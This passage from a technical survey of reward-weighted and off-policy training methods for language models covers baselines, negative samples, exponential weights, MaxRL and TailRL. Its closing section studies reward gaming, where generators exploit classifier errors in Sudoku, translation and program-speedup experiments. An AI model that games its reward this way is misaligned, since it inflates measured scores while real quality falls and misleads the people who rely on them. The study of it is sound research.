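Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their method, AsymRE, uses no importance ratios at all and relies on the choice of baseline V. They prove that in a model with one independent score per reply, the outcome depends on whether V is below the average reward of the training data, which is 0.25 in the toy. These are the toy's final probabilities when it starts from μ and trains on the same fixed dataset:

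| Baseline V | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.171 | 0.514 | 0.314 | 0.571 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.700 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.700 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

At V = 0.2, A has a negative weight and the loss falls without limit, but the probabilities still settle. A's score keeps falling while B's and C's rise at the same rate, which leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. When V is above 0.25, the baseline that reduced noise on fresh samples, training on fixed samples leaves the model writing only B, and no further round of sampling could recover C.

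Below the threshold, the general formula is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)\,(r(y) - V) - \tau,\; 0\big)}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[r] - V},$$

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. When no weight is negative, τ is 0 and this is the reward-weighted distribution from the previous section. Raising V towards the threshold can only remove replies from the final distribution, never add them. If V is below the threshold, the expected reward doesn't fall from one round of sampling and fitting to the next, but a V that is only slightly below can eliminate the best reply early, and a very low V makes progress slow.

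Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, using the same model to generate solutions for 250 steps before replacing it. They set V to the average reward of eight solutions to the same problem, plus an offset. All seven runs collapsed with an offset of 0, but training was stable with an offset of −0.1 on a reward scale from −1 to 1. Accuracy tended to improve as the offset approached 0 from below, so the best setting was close to the one that caused collapse.

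*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a separate test in which AsymRE averaged 48.4 over seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4 for GRPO. AsymRE scored higher on MATH500 (79.2 against 70.2) but lower on all three sets of competition problems from the AMC and AIME.

The importance ratio explains most of the disagreement over the baseline. TOPR can put extra weight on mistakes because the ratio reduces each mistake's influence as the model stops making it. AsymRE has no importance ratio, so it has to limit the negative weights from the start. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) rewrites AsymRE as ordinary REINFORCE plus a term that trains the model to imitate its older version's replies, which is another form of the baseline's pull towards the data. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*,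 interpret the lower baseline as pessimism, the practice of staying close to the data where the data provide little information about the alternatives.

Naive REINFORCE collapsed in the TOPR experiments on GSM8K even though its baseline of 0 was below the average reward, which was roughly 0.33 because about a third of the solutions were incorrect. This result can still fit AsymRE's theory, whose threshold applies to each prompt separately. Any problem that the model solves less than half the time has a negative average reward, so a baseline of 0 is too high for it. The shared parameters of a real model may also make the endlessly falling scores harmful even below the threshold.

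Neither method generally leads to the best policy. Cao and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, such an update can stay at the best policy only if the weights there include the full importance ratio, up to a constant factor. This is why, in the toy example, TOPR with a baseline of 0.25 stops at equal shares of B and C. It reaches C alone only if the baseline is at least 0.5, where B no longer has a positive weight.

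### Learning only from mistakes

On fresh samples, a weight of 1 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones gives the same average update as weights of 0 and −1. This is because the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. The two schemes differ only by a baseline of 1. In practice they produce quite different models, and the difference must come from noise, repeated steps on each batch, and details such as division by length.

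Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on its own answers to MATH problems. They measured the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts was correct, known as pass@k:

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
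| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, correct answers weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training only on wrong answers, with negative weights, nearly matched GRPO's accuracy on a single attempt and kept the variety that helps over many attempts. Training only on correct answers lost that variety. Each positive update raises the probability of the answer the model happened to write and lowers that of every other answer, including correct ones. A negative update takes probability from a wrong answer and spreads it over the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities.

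This works only if the likely alternatives are good. In the toy example, lowering A raises B's score three times as fast as C's, although C is better. Zhu and colleagues also report that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, and that including correct answers with a weight of 0.1 prevented the decline. If half the answers are correct, this weight gives them an effective share of 9%, close to the best range for TOPR.

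Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found weaker results from training on wrong answers alone. They compared training on only correct or only wrong answers with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both, on three models. On a Qwen mathematics model, training on wrong answers alone matched DAPO at 32 attempts. On a model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, training on either kind of answer alone reduced performance. A general-purpose Qwen base model trained only on wrong answers made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text. When trained only on correct answers, the same model learned to guess without reasoning.

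The choice of model explains part of this conflict, since the mathematics model's alternatives to a wrong answer are more likely to be sensible. The length of training probably matters too, since Zhu and colleagues saw a late decline. The findings on the best balance between correct and wrong answers are harder to reconcile. Tang and colleagues got their best validation results by halving the weight of correct answers. Because DAPO's baseline gives the two sides equal total weight, halving leaves correct answers with an effective share of 33%. A share of 17%, within TOPR's best range, did worse. Tang and colleagues trained on recent samples, while TOPR used a fixed dataset, but neither study tests whether this caused the difference.

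The kind of mistake also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) in which near misses gave a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. This fits the reasoning behind AsymRE that a model learns little from another model's mistakes if it would not make them itself.

Negatives are most useful when a checker can recognise failure but not success. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, while one that passes a few public tests may still be wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, found that about 65% of the programs that passed the public tests in one benchmark were incorrect. Their method, NOPO, trains only on the failures. It multiplies the push on each one by

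$$\frac{2u^\beta}{1 + u^\beta}, \qquad u = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β controls how quickly the push fades. Like TOPR's ratio, this factor is 1 at the start and approaches 0 as the text becomes improbable. NOPO also scales each update by the share of replies to the same prompt that passed the checks, so a prompt on which every reply failed has no effect. Such a prompt gives no sign that the model has anything better to fall back on.

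With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, NOPO averaged 52.9% at 16 attempts across five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% before training. On the CodeContests programming problems, the ranking depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt, GRPO solved 37.2%, NOPO 26.9% and the untrained model 25.0%. With 512 attempts, NOPO solved 67.0%, the untrained model 51.1% and GRPO 48.5%.

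## How does the choice of weight change what is learned?

A program can use the reward itself as the weight, give a weight of 1 to every reply above some threshold and 0 to the rest, take an exponential of the reward, or rescale the rewards of all the replies to one prompt. The choice affects which replies to a prompt become more likely and how much each prompt counts in training.

The toy example shows the effect on a single prompt. Suppose again that the model trains to convergence on a large dataset of its own initial replies:

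| Weight | Weights on A, B, C | Final A | Final B | Final C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward r | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| Filter, pass mark 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| Filter, pass mark 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 1, 1.65, 2.72 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 0.380 |
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 1, 148, 22,026 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

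The exponential weight is $e^{r/\beta}$, where β is a temperature that sets how strongly the weight responds to the reward. With only one prompt, dividing all its rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

### Filtering

A filter gives every passing reply the same weight, however good it is. With a pass mark of 0.5, B and C both pass, so the model keeps the data's ratio of three Bs to every C and ends up worse than with raw rewards. A pass mark of 1 leaves only C but discards 90% of the data.

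The simplest version is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the model's own replies that meet a reward threshold. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training, 2023) raises the threshold from one round of fine-tuning to the next.

*STaR* (2022) filters written reasoning, starting from questions and answers without worked solutions. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question, and the program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer. When the model fails, the program gives it the correct answer as a hint, and the model writes reasoning that leads to that answer. Fine-tuning then uses both sets of reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026), which used STaR as a baseline, warns that this method often worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

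*STaR* presents its filter as an approximate policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It departs from the exact gradient by decoding greedily instead of sampling and by taking several gradient steps on each batch. The hinted solutions also depart from it, because the model wrote them in response to a different prompt.

### Exponential weights

Exponential weights follow from a slightly different goal, which is to raise expected reward while staying close to the distribution μ that produced the data. For one prompt, the objective is

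$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

Putting both terms inside one average gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z_\beta - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta), \qquad p_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta},$$

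where $Z_\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to 1 and does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $p_\beta$. By the argument of the earlier section on fixed texts, $p_\beta$ is also the distribution that the model learns from data with weights of $e^{r/\beta}$.

In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived the same formula for simulated robots and animated characters by capping the KL divergence instead of penalising it. Their method fits the policy to stored past actions by maximum likelihood, weighting each action by $e^{A/\beta}$, where A is the advantage. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) applies the method to language models and adds a second KL term that keeps the model near a fixed reference.

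With exponential weights, subtracting a baseline b from the reward multiplies every weight by $e^{-b/\beta}$. For a single prompt, this common factor does not change the target, as *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) points out for robot control. Adding 10 to every reward therefore leaves the exponential target unchanged, whereas it almost stopped the toy model from learning with raw weights. Negative rewards are also harmless, because exponential weights are always positive.

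The baseline matters a great deal when there is more than one prompt. Suppose replies to an easy prompt score about 0.9 and replies to a hard one about 0.1. At β = 0.1, a reply to the easy prompt gets about 3,000 ($e^8$) times the weight of a reply to the hard one. Subtracting each prompt's average reward removes this imbalance. The imbalance may also explain why Peng and colleagues found the baseline crucial to their method's performance.

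### The cost of a low temperature

The toy results make a low temperature look attractive, since the expected reward reaches 0.99 at β = 0.1. The cost is that very few texts do the teaching. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of texts if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single text has all the weight. For one copy each of A, B and C, the weights of 1, 148 and 22,026 give 1.01. The other two texts might as well not be there.

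In a large dataset with the same proportions as the toy example, the effective sample size is 87% of the dataset at β = 1, 22% at β = 0.25 and 10% at β = 0.1. Lowering β further would not take it below 10%, because a tenth of the texts are Cs and all Cs share the top reward. If every text had a slightly different score, the effective sample size would keep falling towards a single text.

The right temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling them all has the same effect as halving β. *AWLS* (2026) tested this on four robotic manipulation tasks, comparing raw advantages with advantages rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

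| Temperature β | Success rate with rescaled advantages (%) | Success rate with raw advantages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 | 46.5 |
| 0.33 | 61.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.2 | 60.5 | 45.0 |
| 0.1 | 58.5 | 37.0 |

These approximate averages over three seeds come from robotics, but the weights are computed the same way for text. Peng and colleagues dealt with the problem more bluntly, by capping the weights at a fixed maximum.

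*Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* drops the exponential and uses the advantage as the weight, with negative values set to zero. The scale of the advantages makes no difference, as with raw rewards. With a baseline of 0.25, the toy model would settle at the same even split between B and C as under TOPR.

### Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood

The exponential target entered text generation with Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*. Their method, RAML, deals with tasks that have a reference output y\*, such as a human translation, and a reward that measures similarity to it. The target is

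$$q(y \mid y^*) \propto e^{r(y,\,y^*)/\tau},$$

where τ is the temperature. This is $p_\beta$ with a μ that treats all possible outputs as equally likely.

RAML samples training texts directly from q by randomly editing the reference. With negative edit distance as the reward, it estimates how many outputs lie at each distance from y\*, multiplies the count for distance e by $e^{-e/\tau}$, samples a distance in proportion to these weighted counts, and makes that many random changes. The model trains on the edited text by ordinary maximum likelihood. It doesn't need to generate text during training, and it can start from random parameters, which REINFORCE failed to do in the MIXER experiments.

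On a speech-recognition benchmark, the error rate fell from 22.2% with standard training to 19.9% at a temperature of τ = 0.9, averaged over four runs. It was 21.7% at τ = 0.6 and 20.4% at τ = 1.0. Norouzi and colleagues were surprised that almost every training target contained errors at the best setting, where five to nine edits were common in a sequence of 20 sounds. English–French translation improved only slightly, from 36.5 to 36.9 BLEU.

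Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction*, showed that RAML has a weakness when one input has several references. It averages the exponential distributions around the references, whereas maximising the reward calls for an exponential of the average reward. For example, with two references, an output that scores 0.6 against both has a higher average reward than a copy of one reference, which scores 1 against that reference and 0 against the other. But at τ = 0.1, RAML favours the copy, whose average exponential before normalisation is about 11,000, compared with 400 for the other output. The two approaches agree when each input has only one reference, which is the usual case. In the paper's tests, RAML did better than maximum likelihood on the metric it trained for but reproduced the reference exactly less often.

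RAML is also limited to rewards that allow direct sampling from q. For example, nobody can produce correct proofs by sampling random edits of an existing one in proportion to a checker's score. For such rewards, a program has to sample from some distribution μ and weight the samples afterwards.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Norouzi and colleagues showed that RAML has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over many outputs. RAML minimises the forward divergence, KL(q‖π), while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π‖q). Training with weights of $e^{r/\beta}$ is related to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in the same way. If the model can represent the target exactly, minimising either divergence gives the same final result.

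When the model can't reproduce the target distribution, the forward and reverse divergences can lead to very different policies. Suppose a reply has two tokens, each 0 or 1, and is correct if they match. The data contain all four combinations equally often, so filtering for correct replies leaves equal numbers of 00 and 11. A model that chooses its two tokens independently can't reproduce that distribution. Weighted likelihood makes each token equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the forward divergence becomes infinite if the model rules out either correct reply. The model then writes both correct replies, but half of its output is wrong. The reverse divergence penalises writing wrong replies more heavily than omitting correct ones. As β falls below 0.5, the best policy begins to favour one correct reply, and at β = 0.1 it writes that reply more than 99.9% of the time.

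Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this is why reasoning models lose variety. With a pass/fail reward, a model that always writes the same correct answer has the same expected reward as one that writes every correct answer. A KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of keeping the base model's proportions, and as β approaches zero, $p_\beta$ approaches the base model's distribution over correct answers. The setting β has a convenient interpretation here. If a fraction a of the base model's answers is correct, the target's fraction is

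$$\frac{a\,e^{1/\beta}}{a\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - a},$$

so going from 10% to 90% requires β ≈ 0.23.

A limited model may not get near that target. In Dymetman's example with five possible outputs, one candidate policy is 93% correct and almost matches the desired proportions, while another is 98% correct but puts most of its probability on a single output. For small enough β, the second policy scores better on the objective. The mechanism is sound, but the evidence that it causes the loss of variety in large models is still indirect, and noisy updates can also eliminate good replies.

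*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that minimising the forward divergence would require intractable sampling from the target. For a pass/fail reward, the difficulty is mainly the number of attempts needed. Discarding wrong replies yields exact samples from the filtered distribution, but each success takes an average of 1/p attempts for a prompt with pass rate p, which is 2 attempts at p = 0.5 and 10,000 at p = 0.0001.

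### How much each prompt counts

If the reward is 1 or 0, the raw reward is already a filter, and every correct reply to a prompt has the same weight. Methods can still differ in how they weight one prompt against another. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Plain REINFORCE follows ∇p, averaged over prompts. If the program instead averages ∇log π over the correct replies alone, the expected update for the prompt is

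$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big|\,y\text{ correct}\big] = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\text{ correct}}\nabla\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla\log p.$$

Davis and Recht generalise this. As long as a reply's weight depends only on its own reward and on how many of the other replies to the prompt succeeded, the average update is the gradient of some function h(p), or h′(p)∇p. Designers usually justify their weights as a way to reduce noise, but the weights also determine h. With an unlimited number of replies per prompt, the multipliers are:

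| Method | Function of p that it maximises | Multiplier of ∇p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Maximum likelihood | log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| GRPO with variance in place of standard deviation | log(p/(1−p)) | 1/(p(1−p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

GRPO's multiplier comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1−p)) for a pass/fail reward, where p is the probability of passing. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the resulting weights as √((1−p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1−p)) for a failure. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division makes the noise equal across prompts but puts extra weight on the easiest and hardest ones. Dr. GRPO, by Liu and colleagues, omits the division and optimizes p itself.

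The updates differ by less than the multipliers do, because ∇p is small when p is near 0 or 1. In a model with one score each for the correct and wrong replies, the update to the correct reply's score is p(1−p) under REINFORCE, √(p(1−p)) under GRPO and 1−p under maximum likelihood. These are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and 0.01, 0.1 and 0.01 at p = 0.99.

Normalisation also evens out exponential targets across prompts. For a pass/fail reward and large β, the target's KL divergence from the starting distribution is about p(1−p)/(2β²), which is 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that dividing the reward by its standard deviation makes this divergence about 1/(2β²) for every prompt.

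Groups used in practice are too small to reach the multipliers in the table. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) notes that a GRPO group of G replies produces an update only if it contains both a success and a failure, which has probability $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. At p = 0.01 and G = 16, this probability is 15%. With G = 16, Davis and Recht's formula gives a multiplier of about 3.7 for GRPO instead of 10.

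### Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning

Fahim Tajwar and colleagues built a training method, MaxRL, around the function log p in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. For a prompt with N sampled replies, of which K are correct, it changes the divisor:

```
K = sum(rewards)                        # rewards are 0 or 1
reinforce_weights = [r / N for r in rewards]
maxrl_weights     = [r / K for r in rewards]   # skip the prompt if K == 0
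```

At least one reply is correct with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, and in that case the average update is ∇p/p. The expected update is therefore

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k,$$

since pass@k for a single prompt equals $1-(1-p)^k$. With one reply per prompt this is REINFORCE, and as N grows it approaches ∇log p. At p = 0.01 the multiplier is 15 for N = 16 and 72 for N = 128. More sampling thus changes the objective itself, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces the noise.

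The practical version also subtracts the group's mean reward, which lowers the order of the expansion from N to N − 1. Leaving out a common factor of 1/N, a group of 16 replies gets these weights:

| Correct replies | Mean subtracted only: success, failure | GRPO: success, failure | MaxRL: success, failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94, −0.06 | 3.87, −0.26 | 15, −1 |
| 8 | 0.50, −0.50 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
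| 15 | 0.06, −0.94 | 0.26, −3.87 | 0.07, −1 |

GRPO treats a rare failure as strongly as a rare success. MaxRL reserves its large weights for rare successes.

The experiments start with image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is possible. The classifier gets a reward of 1 for naming the right class, so log p is the ordinary classification objective. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low initial pass rate, while MaxRL with enough samples closely tracked ordinary training.

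In a second test, a model with 3 million parameters learned to find paths through a million different mazes. At every number of test attempts, MaxRL trained with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO trained with 128, and MaxRL trained with 16 did better than GRPO trained with 128. A third test trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes and then lost much of their pass@k. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at the end.

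The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 replies per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's single-attempt accuracy. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of eight comparisons, and it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts to match GRPO. This reduction assumes a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt, which exists for formal proofs but not for most questions. These runs had no REINFORCE or RLOO baseline, so they compare log p with GRPO's arcsine and provide little evidence about how log p compares with p at this scale.

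Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, describe the difference between REINFORCE and MaxRL in terms of training data. Both fit the model to its own correct replies, but REINFORCE in effect picks prompts in proportion to their pass rates. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, keeping every correct reply similarly favours easy prompts, while giving each solved prompt the same total weight produces the MaxRL update when the samples are fresh. Because that update is ordinary likelihood training on a changing dataset, Song and colleagues could mix it with pretraining text in a single loss. A 124-million-parameter model trained this way solved more reasoning puzzles than one trained in separate stages with the same total computation.

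### Is there a reason to prefer log p?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p. With a single prompt, all of them increase with p and so have the same maximum. With many prompts, a sufficiently flexible model would answer every one correctly whichever function it maximised. Davis and Recht compare the decision to choosing between two standard losses for classifiers, neither of which is best for every task.

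Expected reward and log-likelihood rank updates differently when a model has to trade one prompt against another. Suppose an update can raise either one prompt's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 or another's from 0.5 to 0.9. The second option gains 40 times as much expected reward, but the first raises the log of the pass rate more (0.69 versus 0.59), so maximum likelihood favors the first. The second is better for someone who will use the model's first answer to each question. The first makes more sense if further training or repeated attempts can build on the rare success.

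They also question the name, because they think log p is not naturally a maximum-likelihood objective unless only one output is correct. This objection applies more directly to programming, where many different programs are correct, than to mathematics problems, where p is the probability of a single correct answer that a model can reach through many lines of reasoning.

Davis and Recht allow that the function may affect how training proceeds, and the MaxRL results suggest that this effect is large. The same network learned the image task under the other objective, so the model's limits cannot explain why REINFORCE failed. REINFORCE had trouble starting to learn from prompts that the network rarely answered correctly.

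### Graded rewards

MaxRL requires a pass/fail reward. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every possible pass mark t as a separate test. If $p_t$ is the probability that a reply scores above t, then

$$J = \int_0^1 p_t\,dt, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p_t\,dt.$$

Expected reward is the average pass rate over all pass marks, while TailRL instead averages the logarithm of the pass rate. In the toy example, the pass rate $p_t$ is 0.4 for pass marks below 0.5, which B and C both clear, and 0.1 for higher ones, which only C clears. B's weight is then 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and C's is 1.25 + 0.5/0.1 = 6.25. The average push on B is +0.075, the same as under REINFORCE, but the push on C rises from +0.075 to +0.525.

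With a finite group, the program shares one unit of credit at each pass mark among the replies that clear it. Sorting the N rewards from lowest to highest gives the weights directly:

```
weight, previous = 0, 0
for i, r in enumerate(sorted(rewards)):     # i counts from 0
    weight  += (r - previous) / (N - i)
    previous = r                            # weight now belongs to this reply
```

For the samples A, A, B and C, the weights are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.75. This weighting changes how much good replies count relative to mediocre replies to the same prompt, whereas GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not. If all rewards are 0 or 1, the method reduces to MaxRL.

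TailRL's advantage was largest when top scores were rare. In a maze task with partial credit, Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied the initial chance of finding a shortest path from about 1% down to 0.01%. TailRL, RLOO and GRPO did about equally well from the strongest starting points, but only TailRL learned reliably from the weakest. On a task of clicking the right place in a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar single-attempt accuracy, but TailRL matched RLOO's 1,024-attempt result with 8 attempts on a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 on a 7-billion-parameter one.

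The last test trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to speed up C++ programs. The reward for a correct program was its speedup, so copying the input scored 1, and an incorrect program scored 0. Before training, 74.4% of the outputs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their outputs were correct, and their average reward settled just below 1. The model trained with TailRL made more mistakes but reached an average reward of 2.92, and its best program out of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original.

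This is stronger evidence than a gain in pass@k, because GRPO and RLOO had lower average reward, which is what RLOO maximises. Both stopped exploring before finding the better programs. The result also depended on reliable scores. The experimenters timed programs in a simulator so that random variation could not make a slow program look fast, which matters when the rarest high score gets the largest weight.

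## What goes wrong when the reward comes from a learned classifier?

A classifier's test accuracy is an average over texts that resemble its training data. Reward-weighted training moves the generator towards whatever the classifier scores highly, which may include kinds of text that were rare in the test set. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that reward models (learned classifiers or regressors whose output serves as the reward) can behave very differently from one another on unfamiliar texts, even when trained on the same data.

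Errors on familiar texts also matter, even when they barely reduce the classifier's accuracy. Overrating one bad text in 1,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, but training then makes the generator produce that kind of text more often. The result is reward exploitation, in which the classifier's errors raise the measured reward while the quality that the reward should measure stalls or falls.

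### How a rare error spreads

Suppose 0.1% of a generator's texts contain a flawed pattern that the classifier scores at 0.99, and all other texts score 0.2. Each full round of reweighting and resampling, as in reward-weighted regression, multiplies a text's probability by its reward, so the odds of the flawed pattern grow by a factor of 0.99/0.2 = 4.95 per round. The last column assumes that flawed texts are worthless and that 0.2 is the right score for the other texts.

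| Rounds | Texts with the flaw | Average measured reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.204 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 0.219 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 10.8% | 0.286 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 0.497 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 74.8% | 0.791 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 93.6% | 0.940 | 0.013 |

The problem is easy to miss early. Someone who reads 50 samples after the first round has a 78% chance of seeing no flawed text. Four rounds later, three quarters of the output is flawed, and the measured reward looks excellent.

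The flaw spreads this quickly only because nothing else scores as well. If 1% of the original texts were actually good and also scored 0.99, their share would grow at the same rate, and the model would end up with ten good texts for every flawed one. A real model may not keep that ratio, because it can learn one stock phrase and use it for every prompt, whereas the correct answer changes with each prompt.

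The same calculation works for any trait. Let g be 1 for texts that have the trait and 0 for the rest, and let w be the weight. One full round changes the trait's frequency by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_\mu(g, w)}{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w]}.$$

Reweighting makes a trait more common if the trait has positive covariance with the weights, meaning that it tends to occur in texts with large weights. The trait does not have to be the reason for those weights. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this for exponential weights in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If the model never produces text with the trait, the covariance is zero, so reweighting cannot introduce the trait.

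### Three Sudoku experiments

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced this kind of growth in a text version of Sudoku. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, row by row, and writes the rest. A simple program can check the result, so true quality is easy to measure.

For the first experiment, they trained a small classifier on a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of these labels, 500 (0.05%) were wrong, each marking an invalid grid as valid. Those 500 grids were the only ones in the dataset that ended in 7. The classifier reached 99.3% accuracy on held-out grids, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid full-length grids ending in 7.

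Pang and colleagues then used the classifier's probability as the reward and trained the generator with REINFORCE, starting from a likelihood-trained model and adding a KL penalty. The average reward rose above 0.8, but about 85% of the outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. Plain likelihood training on the grids labelled valid, including the 500 invalid ones, produced valid outputs 74.7% of the time.

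Both methods had the same bad labels to learn from. Likelihood training reproduces the frequencies in its data, and only 0.1% of the grids labelled valid ended in 7. Raising that share to 85% means multiplying the odds by about 5,700, which would take between five and six rounds in the example above.

The experiment is an artificial worst case, because the 7 was a perfect marker of the mislabelled grids and very easy to learn. The second experiment is more worrying because it had no wrong labels. The classifier's training data contained 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, a number appeared twice among the last nine cells, so a classifier could do almost perfectly by checking the last row alone. Its test accuracy was 99.9%. These are the generator's outputs during the first 1,500 training steps:

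| Output | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine cells | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with a repeat | 13,053 | 0.670 |

Invalid grids made up 92.8% of the outputs without a repeat. Avoiding a repeat raised the reward by about 0.31, while getting the rest of the grid right added only 0.016. Policy gradients depend on differences in reward, so they barely pushed the generator toward valid grids.

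In the third experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier was 96.5% accurate on similar grids. It wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in other digits. The generator again reached an average reward above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of its outputs were valid.

### Translations and summaries

The same failures appeared with real data. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on Chinese–English translations in which experts had marked errors, then used it to score each token of a new translation. The experts had reasonably marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") as free of errors, since an ellipsis is rarely the worst part of a sentence. After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the model's translations contained one. The BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for likelihood training.

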